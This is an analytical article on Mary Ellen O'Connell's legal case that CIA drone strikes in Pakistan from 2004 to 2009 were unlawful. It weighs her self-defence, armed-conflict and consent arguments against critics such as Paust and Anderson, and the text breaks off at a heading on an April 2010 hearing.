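# Mary Ellen O'Connell's "Unlawful Killing with Combat Drones": The Legal Case Against CIA Strikes in Pakistan, 2004–2009

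## The paper, the drone campaign and the law it applies

*Unlawful Killing with Combat Drones* (2010), by Mary Ellen O'Connell, examines US drone strikes in Pakistan between 2004 and 2009 under international law. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), a civilian agency, ran the strikes in secret and aimed them at al-Qaeda and Taliban leaders near the Afghan border. O'Connell is a law professor at the University of Notre Dame. According to her Notre Dame Law School profile, *Mary Ellen O'Connell*, she chaired the International Law Association's committee on the use of force from 2005 to 2010 and has taught for the US Defense Department in Germany. The Los Angeles Times profile *In legal battle against drone strikes, she's on the front lines* (2012) reports that she supported drone strikes on enemy fighters in Afghanistan and was in a small minority among American legal scholars.

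O'Connell argues that the whole campaign was unlawful. Under the rules on when a state may use force, she writes, "there is no legal right to resort to drone attacks in Pakistan". This is a stronger claim than saying that most of the strikes were unlawful, because it does not depend on who died in each strike or what the CIA knew. On her account, even a missile that killed a senior al-Qaeda commander and nobody else had no legal basis.

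She describes conditions that would change her conclusion: fighting inside Pakistan that amounted to an armed conflict, an express request for help from its government, and American soldiers instead of CIA officers doing the killing. In her view, these conditions were never all met at once in this period. In *Lawful Use of Combat Drones*, her testimony to a House subcommittee in April 2010, O'Connell (2010) was slightly less categorical. She said the United States could not point to invitations from Pakistan for "most" of its attacks, which leaves open the possibility that some were lawful.

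### Versions of the paper

In October 2009, O'Connell (2009) wrote in a short article for Notre Dame's institute for peace studies that "it is not clear that this action is legal". But in the working paper of November 2009, number 09-43 in Notre Dame's legal research series, she declared the campaign unlawful. A further version followed on 20 December, and a "final draft" in July 2010. Quotations from the paper below come from the July draft, whose full text is public, unless another version is named.

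O'Connell softened her wording between drafts. Jordan Paust, a law professor at the University of Houston who defends the legality of the strikes, noted the changes in *Self-Defense Targetings of Non-State Actors* (2010). O'Connell first wrote that the attacks "violated fundamental law", which became "appear to have violated" in the July draft. She also changed "the only conclusion", that the United States had no legal right to use drones, to "the strongest conclusion".

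The second change made O'Connell's claim both more tentative and wider. In the earlier sentence she denied a right "under the law of self-defense"; in the later one she denies it under the law on resort to force generally, which also covers consent and Security Council authorisation. She also kept a reference to "an unlawful and arguably counter-productive tactic" in the introduction. The July draft has at least one slip that could mislead a reader who turns straight to the end. Its conclusions open by referring to drones in "Afghanistan" between 2004 and 2009, where O'Connell plainly means Pakistan.

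The paper appeared in print in 2012, at page 263 of *Shooting to Kill*, a collection edited by Bronitt, Gani and Hufnagel (2012). The book's subtitle had changed from the planned "The Law Governing Lethal Force in Context" to "Socio-Legal Perspectives on the Use of Lethal Force". Notre Dame's repository lists the chapter as O'Connell (2012), *Killing with Combat Drones*, without "Unlawful", but O'Connell's own list of publications keeps the word. The shorter title is not enough to conclude that she had retreated from her position. The repository's abstract still says that the attacks "cannot be justified under international law", but its figures stop at October 2009, so it was probably carried over from the working paper and is weak evidence of what she thought in 2012.

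### The drone campaign

American drones first fired missiles in Afghanistan in October 2001, in a war that O'Connell regards as lawful. The precedent for Pakistan was a strike in Yemen on 3 November 2002, when CIA officers based in Djibouti fired Hellfire missiles at a vehicle in a thinly populated region. The strike killed all six men inside, including a suspected al-Qaeda "lieutenant" and a young American citizen. The Air Force operated the drones at the time, but the CIA carried out the strike because the Air Force had legal misgivings.

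The United Nations special rapporteur on extrajudicial killing called the strike "a clear case of extrajudicial killing". The US government replied that the law of armed conflict covered the strike and that the UN's human rights commission had no mandate to examine it. O'Connell had concluded by 2004 that the strike was unlawful because it was military force used outside an armed conflict. The strike already raised many of the issues in the later dispute. A civilian agency carried it out instead of the military, in a country whose government was not using military force anywhere on its territory but had, as O'Connell told Congress, apparently given tacit consent.

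The strikes in Pakistan began in June 2004, when a missile near the town of Wana killed the militant Nek Muhammad Wazir and four other people, who may or may not have been Taliban fighters. Reuters, whose count O'Connell uses, found 33 strikes in the twelve months before Barack Obama took office in January 2009 and 39 in roughly his first nine months, a rise from under three a month to more than four. The Los Angeles Times later gave a total of 46 for George W. Bush's whole presidency, relying on groups that track reported attacks. If the counts are comparable, most of Bush's strikes fell in his last year, and more than half of all strikes up to October 2009 came before that spring, when O'Connell says an armed conflict began in Pakistan. The Los Angeles Times put Obama's total at 284 by October 2012, so O'Connell's paper covers the early part of a much longer campaign.

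O'Connell's account of how the strikes were organised relies on Jane Mayer, who reported in *The New Yorker* in October 2009 that the US government ran two drone programmes. The military acknowledged its own, which supported American troops in Afghanistan and Iraq. The CIA's was covert and targeted terrorism suspects around the world, including in countries where the United States had no troops. O'Connell doubts that the two programmes were so separate. A former commander of drone operations at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada told her that every operation was "joint". John Radsan, a former CIA lawyer, indicated to her that officials at the agency's headquarters in Virginia made every decision to fire.

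### The three bodies of law

O'Connell begins with the type of weapon used. The drones of this period fired missiles and dropped bombs, which police don't use even against very dangerous criminals, as O'Connell (2010) pointed out in *Drones under International Law*, her paper for a debate that October with the law professor Kenneth Anderson. A state that uses such weapons is using military force, so she first asks whether it had any right to use that force.

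Under the law on resort to force (*jus ad bellum*), Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits states from using force against one another, with two exceptions. The Security Council may authorise force, and Article 51 allows a state to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". In practice, a government may also invite a foreign state to help it fight on its own soil. O'Connell concludes that none of these grounds applied in Pakistan. The Security Council recognised a right of self-defence after the attacks of 11 September 2001 but did not authorise force against any particular state. As she reads the International Court of Justice, a state may use force in self-defence on another state's territory only if that other state is legally responsible for the armed attack, a requirement known as attribution. Pakistan had not attacked the United States, nor had it expressly invited the strikes. Even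 a state with one of these grounds must show that force was necessary and proportionate.

Humanitarian law (*jus in bello*) governs how the parties fight once an armed conflict exists. It comes chiefly from the Geneva Conventions and custom. It allows soldiers to kill enemy fighters without warning and tolerates some civilian deaths, within limits. O'Connell applies it second, arguing that even if Pakistan was at war with its own militants and had asked for American help, the strikes would have broken these rules.

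Human rights law protects life at all times. Outside armed conflict, it lets the state kill only when this is absolutely necessary to defend someone from unlawful violence, and police must generally give a warning first, which nobody can do from a drone. O'Connell uses this law to limit what Pakistan could agree to, and she does so in her discussion of resort to force rather than in a separate section. A government with no armed conflict on its territory has to rely on policing, and it cannot authorize a foreign state to do what it may not do itself.

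Her arguments therefore depend on one another only in part, and a critic who defeats one of them gains less than might appear.

| If a critic shows that … | O'Connell loses | O'Connell keeps |
|---|---|---|
| a state may defend itself against an armed group directly, wherever the group is | the need for attribution to Pakistan, and with it the need for Pakistan's consent | necessity and proportionality; the human rights limits on killing outside armed conflict; the objections to how the CIA fought |
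| an armed conflict existed in Pakistan before spring 2009 | the claim that missiles had no lawful place there in those years | the need for self-defence or consent as a ground for striking on Pakistani soil; the objections to how the CIA fought |
| Pakistan gave valid consent | the objection to strikes that formed part of Pakistan's own war from spring 2009 | the case against earlier strikes, since Pakistan could not consent to war measures in peacetime; the objections to how the CIA fought |
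| the strikes obeyed humanitarian law | the fallback argument | the whole case on resort to force |

The most damaging criticism combines rows of the table. A critic who establishes both a right of self-defence against al-Qaeda itself and an armed conflict with it that extends into Pakistan would refute nearly everything in the first half of the paper. The Obama administration made roughly this argument.

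### Koh's speech

The government offered no public legal argument for the strikes between 2004 and 2009. The CIA described them only as "lawful, aggressive, precise and effective", a phrase the Catholic magazine America quoted in *flying blind* (2010). On 25 March 2010, Harold Koh, the State Department's Legal Adviser, addressed the American Society of International Law in Washington. Dworkin (2010), in *Obama Administration Announces Legal Basis for Drone Attacks*, called the speech the first legal defence of the policy. O'Connell had chaired a panel on drones at the same meeting a few hours earlier, according to *Koh on targeted killing* (2010), a post on the law blog IntLawGrrls.

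In *The Obama Administration and International Law* (2010), Koh said in one sentence that the United States was in an armed conflict with al-Qaeda, the Taliban and "associated forces", and that it could also use force under its inherent right of self-defence. An armed conflict brings in the rules under which soldiers may kill without warning, while self-defence justifies sending force across a border. Koh did not say whether the government needed both grounds, but he remarked that a state in an armed conflict "or in legitimate self-defense" owes its targets no legal process before it kills them, which suggests that he thought either was enough. He added that the decision to strike a particular person in a particular place would depend on the imminence of the threat, the sovereignty of the other states involved, and their willingness and ability to suppress the threat. The passage on the use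 of force does not mention Pakistan or the CIA.

Koh then answered four objections. He argued that singling out a leader does not break the laws of war, because members of an enemy armed group are lawful targets, and cited the American airmen who shot down the planner of the attack on Pearl Harbor. He also said that advanced weapons are not unlawful in themselves, that the strikes were not extrajudicial killings, and that they did not violate the American ban on assassination.

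O'Connell's central objection is that the strikes took place outside any battle, and this is not among the four objections Koh answers. She accepts that soldiers may kill an enemy commander in battle and that drones are lawful weapons there. The charge of extrajudicial killing comes closest to her objection, but Koh's answer to it presupposes an armed conflict or a valid claim of self-defence, both of which she disputes.

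In the July draft, O'Connell replied that a right to kill al-Qaeda members wherever they are ignores the law of state responsibility, and that a host government's consent does not make such killings lawful where no hostilities are under way. In April she had told Congress that Koh had dropped the Bush administration's phrase "Global War on Terror" but kept many of that administration's practices. By October she was also attacking the test of willingness and ability. She argued that no legal rule allows force against weak states but forbids it against strong ones, so anyone who claims a right to strike in Yemen must also claim it for Germany or Canada. This last argument is weaker than it looks, because O'Connell also holds that force must be a last resort, and a defender of the strikes can say that it is never the last resort in a country whose police will make the arrest.

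### Sources and secrecy

The paper bases its legal argument on judgments of the International Court of Justice and the European Court of Human Rights, the Red Cross's 2005 study of customary humanitarian law and its 2009 guidance on who may be attacked, and Nils Melzer's treatise *Targeted Killing in International Law* (2008), all of which readers can check. Anderson, who argues the opposing side, also regards Melzer's book as the leading treatise, but complains that its views are remote from the American political centre. O'Connell takes her definition of armed conflict from a less independent source, a 2008 report by the International Law Association committee that she chaired.

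The factual claims are less well supported. Much of the account of how the CIA worked comes from Mayer's article, and the death figures come from researchers and commentators who compiled or cited public reports. Some important details come from private conversations, including one by telephone with the former commander at Nellis, who spoke on condition of anonymity. For the claim that CIA officers have no training in the law of armed conflict, O'Connell cites an email from William Banks, an expert on national security law, and her conversation with Radsan.

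The United States released no official data, and the CIA would not disclose where it operated, how it selected targets or how many people it had killed. The US and Pakistani governments kept journalists out of the border region. Philip Alston, then the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, said in December 2009 that nobody could judge the programme's legality without knowing whether Pakistan permitted the strikes, how the CIA chose its targets and what it did to spare civilians. O'Connell (2009) disagreed in *Drones and the Law*, writing that "we know plenty".

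This is fair for the first half of her case. Outsiders could see whether there was fighting in Pakistan, and because she insists on express, public consent, a secret agreement with Pakistan's government would not have counted. No similar rule makes up for the lack of public information about targeting and precautions. In a note to the July draft, O'Connell writes that she has "found no evidence" of the United States taking precautions to protect civilians in Pakistan. In the conclusions, she makes the stronger claim that it apparently took none of the necessary precautions.

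## Whether the United States could claim self-defence

O'Connell's argument on self-defence draws on public legal sources, first the text of the UN Charter and then several decisions of the International Court of Justice. She concludes that the United States had no right to defend itself inside Pakistan because Pakistan had not attacked it.

### From the Charter to Pakistan

O'Connell reads the ban in Article 2(4) as covering all force above a low minimum. A single shot across a border probably falls below that minimum, but a missile exceeds it. Since the Security Council had not authorised the use of force, the United States had to rely on Article 51 and show that it had suffered an armed attack.

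The International Court of Justice has interpreted "armed attack" narrowly. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the United States claimed to be helping El Salvador defend itself against Nicaragua, which was arming rebels there. The Court held that low-level shipments of weapons were not an armed attack. Iran brought the *Oil Platforms* case after the US Navy destroyed Iranian installations in the Gulf, and in 2003 the Court found that the attacks on shipping cited by the United States did not meet the standard "even taken cumulatively". O'Connell infers that frontier incidents and sporadic rocket fire are not armed attacks either, and that most terrorist attacks are crimes. She contrasts them with Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990, where everyone knew who the attacker was and the occupation was a continuing wrong that force could undo. After a terrorist attack, the victim first has to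 find out who did it, and by then a military response may be an unlawful reprisal rather than defence.

This part of the argument does little to weaken the case for the drone strikes. The Security Council treated the attacks of 11 September as grave enough to trigger Article 51, and O'Connell agrees. Her case depends on the requirement that an attack be attributable to the host state, for which she cites two later decisions. In its 2004 advisory opinion on Israel's wall in occupied Palestinian territory, the Court described Article 51 as covering an "armed attack by one State against another State". In *Congo v. Uganda* (2005), the Court found that Uganda had broken the ban on force by sending troops into Congo after years of raids by armed groups based there. Congo did not control the groups, and in O'Connell's view Pakistan was no more responsible for al-Qaeda.

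She also rejects "hot pursuit", a justification that American media had reported. At sea, a coastal state's officers may chase a suspect from its own waters onto the high seas to arrest him, provided they keep him in sight. No such right exists on land, and missiles cannot be used to arrest anyone. O'Connell accepts that police raids across a border might be lawful in limited cases when the neighbouring state has neglected its duty to control crime, especially if that state has collapsed. But the United States did not regard Pakistan as a failed state, and she adds in her October 2010 debate paper that such countermeasures may not involve military force.

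### Paust's reply

Article 51 does not say who must carry out the attack. Paust points out that Article 2(4) does use the word "state", so the drafters could have limited Article 51 to attacks by states and chose not to. He and O'Connell both cite Judge Rosalyn Higgins's separate opinion in the Wall case, for opposite conclusions. Higgins wrote that nothing in the text of Article 51 confines self-defence to attacks by states. She traced that limit to the Court's judgment in *Nicaragua* and, with reservations, accepted it as the law as it stood. Her opinion therefore supports Paust on the text of the Charter and O'Connell on the Court's interpretation of it.

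Paust draws on O'Connell's earlier work to argue that the Wall opinion has little bearing on attacks from abroad. In 2005 she had compared Israel's situation to that of a state facing terrorism from its own nationals on its own soil, because Israel controlled the territory from which the attacks came. The Court also used that control to distinguish the case from the attacks of 11 September.

Paust's main precedent is the *Caroline* affair. In December 1837, rebels against British rule in Canada held an island in the Niagara River, and the steamer *Caroline* was bringing them supplies from the American side. About fifty men under a British naval commander crossed at night, set fire to the ship at its American mooring and sent it over the falls, killing at least one American. Britain did not claim that the United States was behind the rebels. Daniel Webster, the US Secretary of State, accepted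 that necessity could justify force on the soil of a country at peace, but denied that Britain had shown it. Paust concludes that self-defence against an armed group required neither attributing the group's attacks to the host state nor obtaining that state's consent.

The Caroline precedent also causes problems for Paust. Webster required a necessity that was "instant, overwhelming, and leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". The CIA had plenty of time to deliberate. It worked from a list of names and, according to Jane Mayer's reporting, tried as many as sixteen times to kill a single Taliban leader. Paust answers that the modern limits are more flexible than Webster wanted, but he then needs another authority for the looser standard. The affair also took place more than a century before the UN Charter, when no treaty generally banned states from using force.

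Paust's later examples include some seventy-five cruise missile strikes that President Clinton ordered on al-Qaeda in Afghanistan in August 1998, after the bombings of two American embassies in East Africa. Clinton told the Security Council that he was acting in self-defence. Other governments said little, and Paust records in his notes that scholars disagree about what this meant. Jules Lobel saw acquiescence, while Christine Gray thought that most states were opposed.

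The Security Council's resolutions of September 2001 are stronger evidence. The Council affirmed the right of self-defence without naming any state as the attacker, and NATO took the same position. O'Connell is right that the resolutions did not authorise force against a particular state, but Paust's argument requires only the Council's recognition that an armed group's attack can trigger the right.

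Paust bases the self-defence claim in Pakistan less on the attacks of 2001 than on those happening at the time. Al-Qaeda and Taliban fighters were attacking American troops in Afghanistan, directing some of the attacks from Pakistan and crossing a border that neither country controlled. He imagines terrorists in Mexico firing rockets at Fort Bliss, an army base in Texas, and doubts that any state would wait for Mexico's consent before stopping them. The example is persuasive because the attack is still under way. It offers less support for a strike on a commander in his house, unless one accepts, as Paust does, that everyone directing a continuing series of attacks remains a lawful target between attacks.

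### Two readings of *Congo v. Uganda*

O'Connell says that such cross-border attacks give no right of self-defence unless the host state is responsible for them. She relies on paragraph 301 of *Congo v. Uganda*, in which the Court declined to treat Congo's inaction as "tolerating" the armed groups. From this she concludes that even Congo's inability to stop the groups gave Uganda no right to attack them on Congolese soil. But in that paragraph the Court was rejecting Uganda's counter-claim that Congo had broken its own obligations by tolerating the groups, not deciding whether Uganda could attack them.

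Paragraph 147 is more relevant. The Court had already found that Uganda had no right of self-defence against Congo, so it saw "no need to respond", as Paust quotes it, to the parties' arguments about whether, and when, a state may defend itself against "large-scale attacks by irregular forces". The Court therefore left open very nearly the question on which the legality of the drone strikes depends.

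O'Connell acknowledges this in the July draft. She notes that the raids into Uganda killed dozens of people, and that one could predict "a different assessment of state responsibility" after large-scale attacks, which would indicate that Congo had either consented to the force or lost control of the territory. A defender of the strikes could accept that prediction and answer that Pakistan had lost control of its border region. In her October debate paper, O'Connell dropped the qualification and wrote only that Uganda needed to take defensive measures on its own territory.

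Paust also reads too much into the judgment. In paragraph 144 the Court said that Ugandan operations outside Congo's consent "must stand or fall by reference to self-defence". Paust takes this as an implied recognition that self-defence against an armed group can be lawful without the host's consent. But the Court only identified the test there. It did not say whether force against an armed group can pass that test, and Uganda failed it. Judges Kooijmans and Simma said in separate opinions that such force can pass. Uganda had also seized towns and airports far from its border, so its campaign is hard to compare with a missile fired at one house. The case supports O'Connell on smaller raids but leaves the broader question of self-defence against armed groups undecided.

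### The war of 2001

Paust's most awkward point for O'Connell is that she wrote in a 2003 review that the use of force in Afghanistan in 2001 "was lawful self-defense". Under her rule that force is lawful only against a state responsible for the attack, that would mean the Taliban government was responsible for 11 September. Paust says nobody has ever proved that the Taliban had the control over al-Qaeda that attribution would require. Although his own rule is less strict, he was more critical of the war, which he thought lawful against al-Qaeda but "highly problematic" against the Taliban.

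O'Connell comes closest to answering Paust in the October paper, though she does not address the argument to him. She argues that the war of self-defence ended in 2002, when a *loya jirga*, a national assembly, established a new Afghan leadership. From then on, foreign troops were fighting an insurgency at that government's invitation. In her view, the 2001 war aimed to destroy al-Qaeda's capacity to attack, which existed where the Taliban protected it, so the necessity ended when the Taliban fell.

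If this is right, the original right of self-defence had expired two years before the first strike in Pakistan. But O'Connell explains only how the right ended. Her own test requires control of a group, and protecting a group is less than controlling it, so it remains unclear how the right arose. An end date in 2002 also does not answer Paust's argument, which relies on later attacks on American troops.

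### Weak states and strong ones

Kenneth Anderson, who debated O'Connell at Washington University on 8 October 2010, wanted the government to rest its case on self-defence alone if necessary. In *Predators Over Pakistan*, published in the Washington Examiner shortly before Koh's speech, he argued that war in the legal sense requires sustained fighting, and that an isolated covert strike may not qualify. If the government defends a strike only as the killing of combatants, and there is no armed conflict, the strike is, other things being equal, the extrajudicial execution that its critics allege. Self-defence avoids this problem because it covers smaller uses of force, provided they are necessary and proportionate.

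Anderson presented this as a long-standing American position. He quoted Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's Legal Adviser in 1989, who claimed a right to strike terrorists in a state that "has failed to respond effectively to a demand that the attacks be stopped". Two weeks after the debate, in *Self-Defense and Non-International Armed Conflict in Drone Warfare* (Opinio Juris, 2010), he treated the strikes in Pakistan as part of the existing war. He kept self-defence as a separate justification, particularly for strikes against future enemies with no link to al-Qaeda.

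O'Connell answered that American practice cannot displace the Charter. Every UN member had reaffirmed the Charter's rules on force at the 2005 World Summit, so contrary practice violated those rules and could not create new law. This argument answers the claim that custom has replaced Article 51, but not Paust's claim that he is applying Article 51 as written.

O'Connell also replied that members of terrorist groups lived in Germany and Canada too. Anderson answered that nobody was proposing "Predators over Paris", a response he credits in Opinio Juris to a government lawyer. On this view, territorial integrity gives way only where a state cannot or will not control its territory.

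*The International Law Framework Regulating the Use of Armed Drones* (2016) offers an answer to O'Connell's objection that the law has no separate rule for weak states. It treats whether a state is "unable or unwilling" to stop a group's attacks as part of the ordinary requirement of necessity. Her comparison therefore defeats a claim to strike anywhere, but not a claim to strike only where the host state cannot or will not stop the attacks. Even then, the attacking state may have to ask the host for permission first, must report its action to the Security Council, and must stop once the group no longer poses an immediate or imminent threat.

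The same article is closer to Paust's position on the underlying dispute. It calls self-defence against an independent armed group "controversial at best" before 2001, but concludes that the law "appears to have changed" because later practice is broad and extensive. It acknowledges that academics still disagree and that the Wall opinion implies otherwise.

Recent state practice is ambiguous. India bombed sites in Pakistan on 7 May 2025, after gunmen had killed 26 people in Kashmir. Its foreign secretary complained that Pakistan had taken no "demonstrable step" against terrorist groups on its territory, which resembles the "unwilling or unable" argument. But India also alleged that the attackers had links to Pakistan, so it did not rely on that argument alone. Pakistan denied involvement and called the strikes an act of war.

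### Whether force was the last resort

A state that has a right of self-defence must still show that using force is necessary. For O'Connell, this means that no alternatives are left and that force has a reasonable prospect of achieving its defensive purpose. She argued both points in a debate with Benjamin Wittes of the Brookings Institution at Fordham University in New York on 23 October 2010. The debate was titled "Is Targeted Killing Legal?", according to Notre Dame Law School's *Professor O'Connell Analyzes Legality of Drone Warfare*.

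An account published by the Foreign Policy Association reports that Wittes thought policing was unworkable in Pakistan and Yemen. He argued that militants could use the Afghan border as a shield if American forces stopped there, and said he knew of no state in history that would have respected a border on those terms. O'Connell replied that the United States had worked with Yemen's police before 2000. She also cited Britain's campaign against the Irish Republican Army, which combined law enforcement with a political process.

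The Irish example is weaker than the Yemeni one, because Britain governed Northern Ireland and had its own police and soldiers there. In the July draft, O'Connell has better evidence from Pakistan itself, whose authorities arrested several Taliban leaders in 2010. But the best known of them, Abdul Ghani Baradar, was captured in Karachi. His arrest shows that Pakistan could sometimes make arrests, but not whether it could have made them in Waziristan, where the strikes took place.

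Wittes also objected to O'Connell's reliance on the International Court of Justice, because the United States does not accept its compulsory jurisdiction. Jurisdiction determines who can sue the United States and has no bearing on what the Charter means. Anderson made a better version of the point in Opinio Juris' *The Mary Ellen O'Connell and Benjamin Wittes Debate on Targeted Killing*, warning that lawyers tend to give too much weight to formal documents such as the Court's opinions and too little to what states do.

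In the exchange that drew most attention, which Wittes recounts in *Is Barack Obama a Serial Killer?* (2010), he told O'Connell that her theory made the president a serial killer and that, since he plainly was not one, the theory must be defective. She refused to say "murder", a word she reserved for people who had stood trial, but said that the country's leaders had been willing to engage in "unlawful killing". Wittes's argument shows how serious her conclusion is but does not identify a false premise. A state can breach Article 2(4) without every official involved being guilty of murder, which is a separate question of criminal law.

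### Whether the strikes worked

O'Connell's argument about the prospect of success relies on *How Terrorist Groups End* (2008), by Seth Jones and Martin Libicki of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. They examined 648 groups active between 1968 and 2006, of which 244 were still active, 136 had splintered and 268 had ended outright. Of the groups that had ended, 43 per cent had joined a political process, 40 per cent had been broken up by police and intelligence services, 10 per cent had won, and 7 per cent had been defeated by military force. Jones and Libicki recommended making policing and intelligence the backbone of American efforts against al-Qaeda.

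The study is weaker evidence against Wittes than the Foreign Policy Association's writer suggested in calling it "fairly damning". Governments tend to send armies against the groups that police cannot handle, so the low figure for military force partly reflects harder cases. Jones and Libicki found force more effective against large, well-armed groups fighting an insurgency, a description that fits the Taliban. They also measured whether groups ended, whereas self-defence aims only to halt attacks, which a strike could do even if the group survived.

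David Kilcullen, a counter-insurgency expert, objected more specifically that the strikes produced new enemies. Writing with Andrew Exum in *The New York Times* in 2009, he argued that each dead civilian meant "an alienated family, a new desire for revenge, and more recruits". In April of that year he urged Congress to call off the strikes. O'Connell quotes this testimony at length, but it is more mixed than her use of it suggests. Kilcullen conceded that the strikes were damaging al-Qaeda's leadership and that some people in the tribal areas liked them. He said the anger was mainly in the rest of Pakistan. American officials told researchers that militants were killing suspected informers in their own ranks and discussing a move to Yemen or Somalia.

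Later researchers had enough data to test these claims. Patrick Johnston and Anoop Sarbahi (2016) found that strikes in Pakistan from 2007 to 2011 were associated with fewer and less deadly militant attacks, though they cautioned that their data could not establish cause. Asfandyar Mir and Dylan Moore (2019) estimated that the programme was associated with nine to thirteen fewer insurgent attacks a month in the affected area, which had about twenty-one a month in the year before. They attributed much of the fall to militants' fear of being watched and hit, since the deaths alone could not account for it.

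Anouk Rigterink (2021) compared strikes that killed a group's leader with strikes that narrowly missed one, and her results were less favourable. Groups carried out more attacks after a hit than after a miss, by about 48 to 70 per cent in three of the following six months. The findings are compatible, because a campaign can reduce violence overall even if killing a leader leaves his followers less restrained. But Rigterink's result does count against killing leaders as a method, and leaders were the CIA's declared targets.

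The three studies don't settle whether the strikes were necessary in O'Connell's sense, because they measured violence inside Pakistan, most of it against Pakistanis. An American claim of self-defence depends on attacks against the United States and its troops in Afghanistan. A fall in bombings in Peshawar would help justify the strikes if the strikes were part of Pakistan's own war, which would require both a war in Pakistan and Pakistan's consent.

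## Whether there was a war in Pakistan, and whether Pakistan consented

O'Connell argues that there was no armed conflict in Pakistan until the spring of 2009 and that Pakistan's government never validly agreed to the strikes. The date matters because, she writes, "everyone is a civilian" outside an armed conflict. That includes an al-Qaeda commander, whom the state may kill only when a police officer would be allowed to.

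### The definition of armed conflict

O'Connell's test requires organised armed groups engaged in fighting of some intensity. It comes from the 2008 report of a committee she chaired at the International Law Association, a private body whose reports are not legally binding. She mentioned her role as chair when she relied on the report before Congress in April 2010, but not in the July draft's note citing it.

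Her role is a reason to treat the test with care, but the test is not hers alone. The committee had seventeen members from thirteen countries, and the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal had used both criteria in 1995, in the case of Duško Tadić. The members wrote in the International Law Association's *Final Report on the Meaning of Armed Conflict in International Law* (2010) that the American claim to be fighting a "global war on terror" had prompted the study.

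The committee expected an organised group to have a command structure and be able to train, recruit, communicate and supply itself. It excluded criminal gangs and minor border clashes. The smallest engagement it found classed as an armed conflict was a battle in Argentina, where soldiers fought armed militants for thirty hours.

O'Connell says that an armed conflict began in Pakistan when Taliban fighters tried to take over Buner, a district about a hundred kilometres from Islamabad, and the army drove them back. She says that the government had sought stability by peaceful means until 2009, and that many American missiles landed in areas where it was trying to prevent a war.

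### The army's earlier campaigns

By the time of the fighting in Buner, the Pakistani army had been fighting in the tribal areas on and off for five years. In March 2004 thousands of troops fought militants near Wana, in South Waziristan, for about twelve days and lost more than forty men. The first American missile strike killed the militants' leader, Nek Muhammad, that June. In October 2007 Pakistani jets bombed villages around Mir Ali, in North Waziristan, and the army reported about two hundred deaths in four days. In August 2008 the army began an offensive in Bajaur with tanks and aircraft. It lasted about six months and drove hundreds of thousands of people from their homes.

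If thirty hours of fighting in Argentina amounted to an armed conflict, it is hard to see why twelve days at Wana did not. O'Connell's best answer is that the fighting stopped. The government made peace with Nek Muhammad in April 2004, though the deal soon broke down, and it signed further truces in 2005 and 2006. Her description of a government trying to avoid war fits those years fairly well, but it does not fit the later fighting in Bajaur. By then many of the militant factions had united under Baitullah Mehsud as the Pakistani Taliban. On O'Connell's own test, the conflict began no later than August 2008, so part of the surge in strikes at the end of the Bush presidency took place during it.

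The earlier date gives defenders of the strikes only limited help. O'Connell notes that many groups called themselves Taliban but only some were organised armed groups. Some of the groups were not fighting Pakistan. Maulvi Nazir, a commander in South Waziristan, had an understanding with the Pakistani army and sent his men to fight in Afghanistan, so a missile fired at his followers was not part of Pakistan's own war, in 2008 or afterwards.

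### Killing in peacetime

O'Connell applies the standard for police to the years without an armed conflict. She takes it partly from *McCann v. United Kingdom* (1995). In that case, British soldiers in Gibraltar had shot dead three members of the Irish Republican Army who they believed were about to set off a car bomb. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that the soldiers had acted in good faith, but found by ten votes to nine that Britain had violated the right to life, in part because the authorities could have stopped the three at the border. O'Connell also cites the 1990 UN Basic Principles on firearms, under which police may shoot to kill only when this is "strictly unavoidable in order to protect life".

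O'Connell rules out armed drones in law enforcement because their operators cannot give a warning. That reason is too broad, since the Basic Principles let police shoot without warning if a warning would endanger lives or be pointless. The requirement of an immediate threat is a much greater obstacle to drone strikes, because a commander at home in Waziristan was seldom about to kill anyone.

The sources also bind the two governments less directly than O'Connell implies. Neither the United States nor Pakistan belongs to the European human rights system. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which she also cites, forbids arbitrary killing, but Pakistan ratified it only in June 2010. For Pakistan's duties in the period she covers, she has to rely on customary law, which is a reasonable basis for a ban on arbitrary killing but a less certain one for every detail of the police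 standard.

Paust objects that the Covenant did not protect the people attacked with drones. A state owes Covenant duties to those within its territory, its jurisdiction or its "power or effective control", and in his view the ability to hit someone with a missile is not control over him. He thinks *McCann* is irrelevant for the same reason, because Britain controlled Gibraltar and could make arrests there. Nils Melzer, whose treatise both sides cite, argues, by contrast, that the power to kill a person is sufficient control.

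Paust's reading had good legal support in 2010. In 2001 the European Court of Human Rights had refused to hear a case brought by families of people killed when NATO bombed Belgrade, ruling that the bombing had not brought the victims within the attackers' jurisdiction. But the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, took a broader view in 2018. It extended the right to life to anyone whom a state's military activities affect directly and foreseeably, an interpretation the United States does not accept.

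Paust's objection also does not address O'Connell's main use of human rights law, which is to limit what Pakistan could authorise on its own territory. He also argues that a killing in lawful self-defence is not "arbitrary", but this argument depends on the disputed reading of Article 51.

### Whether the Afghan war had crossed the border

Even if Pakistan had no war of its own, the war in Afghanistan may have spread there. Paust says it had reached parts of Pakistan by 2004 at the latest. He argues that the theatre of war expands to include any area from which people take a direct part in the fighting, so it would include the place in Pakistan from which a Taliban leader directs attacks by telephone. This reasoning works well for a command post near the border, but taken literally, it would also extend the war to a flat in Hamburg if someone directed attacks from there.

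Paust is stricter than O'Connell about what counts as a war. He thinks an armed group must control territory and have a semblance of government before a state can be at war with it, so the United States could not be at war with al-Qaeda as such. He warns that O'Connell's lower threshold might allow the sprawling war she opposes.

Anderson (2010), in written testimony for a House subcommittee, left open whether the conflict covered all of Pakistan or only the border zones where there was open fighting. In reports of 2011 and 2015, the Red Cross took a middle position, accepting that humanitarian law can apply when fighting spills into a neighbouring country, but not that it applies to a fighter wherever in the world he goes. On that view, humanitarian law would plausibly apply in much of Waziristan.

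Anderson had adopted a broader view by the time he wrote *Targeted Killing and Drone Warfare* (2011), his essay on what he calls the "legal geography of war". He explains that a single strike is too small to be an armed conflict, so the laws of war cover it only if lawyers may treat it and the fighting elsewhere as one conflict. The US government does so, on the ground that a war extends to wherever its participants go.

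Anderson defends this view mainly by pointing to the consequences of rejecting it. If crossing a border or lying low ended the war for a fighter, he could leave and rejoin it as he pleased, and his enemy would have reason never to stop shooting. Anderson dismisses "theaters of war" and "active battlefields" as operational terms with no legal force. In his account, critics began to insist on geographical limits because the Bush administration was claiming that the laws of war applied everywhere, chiefly so that it could detain and interrogate people. For a time he accepted such limits himself and justified strikes beyond them as self-defence.

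### The hearing of April 2010

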